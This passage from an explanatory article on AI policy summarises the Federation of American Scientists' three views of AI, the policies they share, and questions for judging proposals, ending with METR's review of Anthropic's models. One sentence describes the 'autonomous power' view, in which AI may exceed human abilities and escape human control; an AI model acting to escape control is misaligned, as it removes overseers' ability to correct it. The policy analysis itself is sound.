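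The stories may be more useful than the numbers. A good story shows a point at which somebody could have stopped the disaster, such as when a laboratory failed to check who was ordering its chemicals. If that gap is cheap to close, a government can close it without knowing whether the probability of an attack is one in 500 or one in 50,000.

### Policies for several futures

The Federation of American Scientists also looks for measures that don't depend on one forecast. Its advice, which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, begins with three views of AI. In the "mirage" view, AI is mostly hype, and the dangers are fraud, wasted money and tools that don't work. In Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view, AI resembles electricity and will change society over decades. In the "autonomous power" view, AI may soon exceed human abilities and escape human control.

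People with different views can support some of the same policies for different reasons. Better testing would expose a fraudulent product, help a hospital see where a useful product fails, and give warning of a dangerous one. More openness from companies would help in all three cases, as would officials who understand the technology. The shared policies also include tighter security for models, independent review of high-risk uses, stronger cyber defences and plans for when prevention fails. Choosing policies that people with different views can support follows the idea behind robust decision-making, but without the computer models.

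Some recommendations on the list are less robust than others. One is to delay or restrict broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. Applied to open models, this is the kind of sacrifice that Narayanan and Kapoor think a government cannot justify by citing a speculative danger. The analysis also relies mainly on the second and third views, because its subject is global risk. Someone who holds the mirage view might consider several of the proposals a waste of money.

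The advice is most helpful for measures that cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. It doesn't show how much to spend on them. In Jones's calculation, that amount depended on both the size of the risk and how far money reduces it. The advice also can't settle whether to halt development, since a halt would sacrifice a great deal if AI is a normal technology and might be essential if it isn't. To make that decision, a government still needs to estimate how likely each future is, even if only as a range.

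The federation suggests asking five questions of any proposal: who or what is supposed to act, what evidence and comparisons the proposal relies on, which danger or benefit it addresses, what would show that it is mistaken, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. For AI that speeds up AI research, that evidence may come too late. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's models as of 15 July sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. If METR's estimate of the pace is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would once have made in thirty-two.
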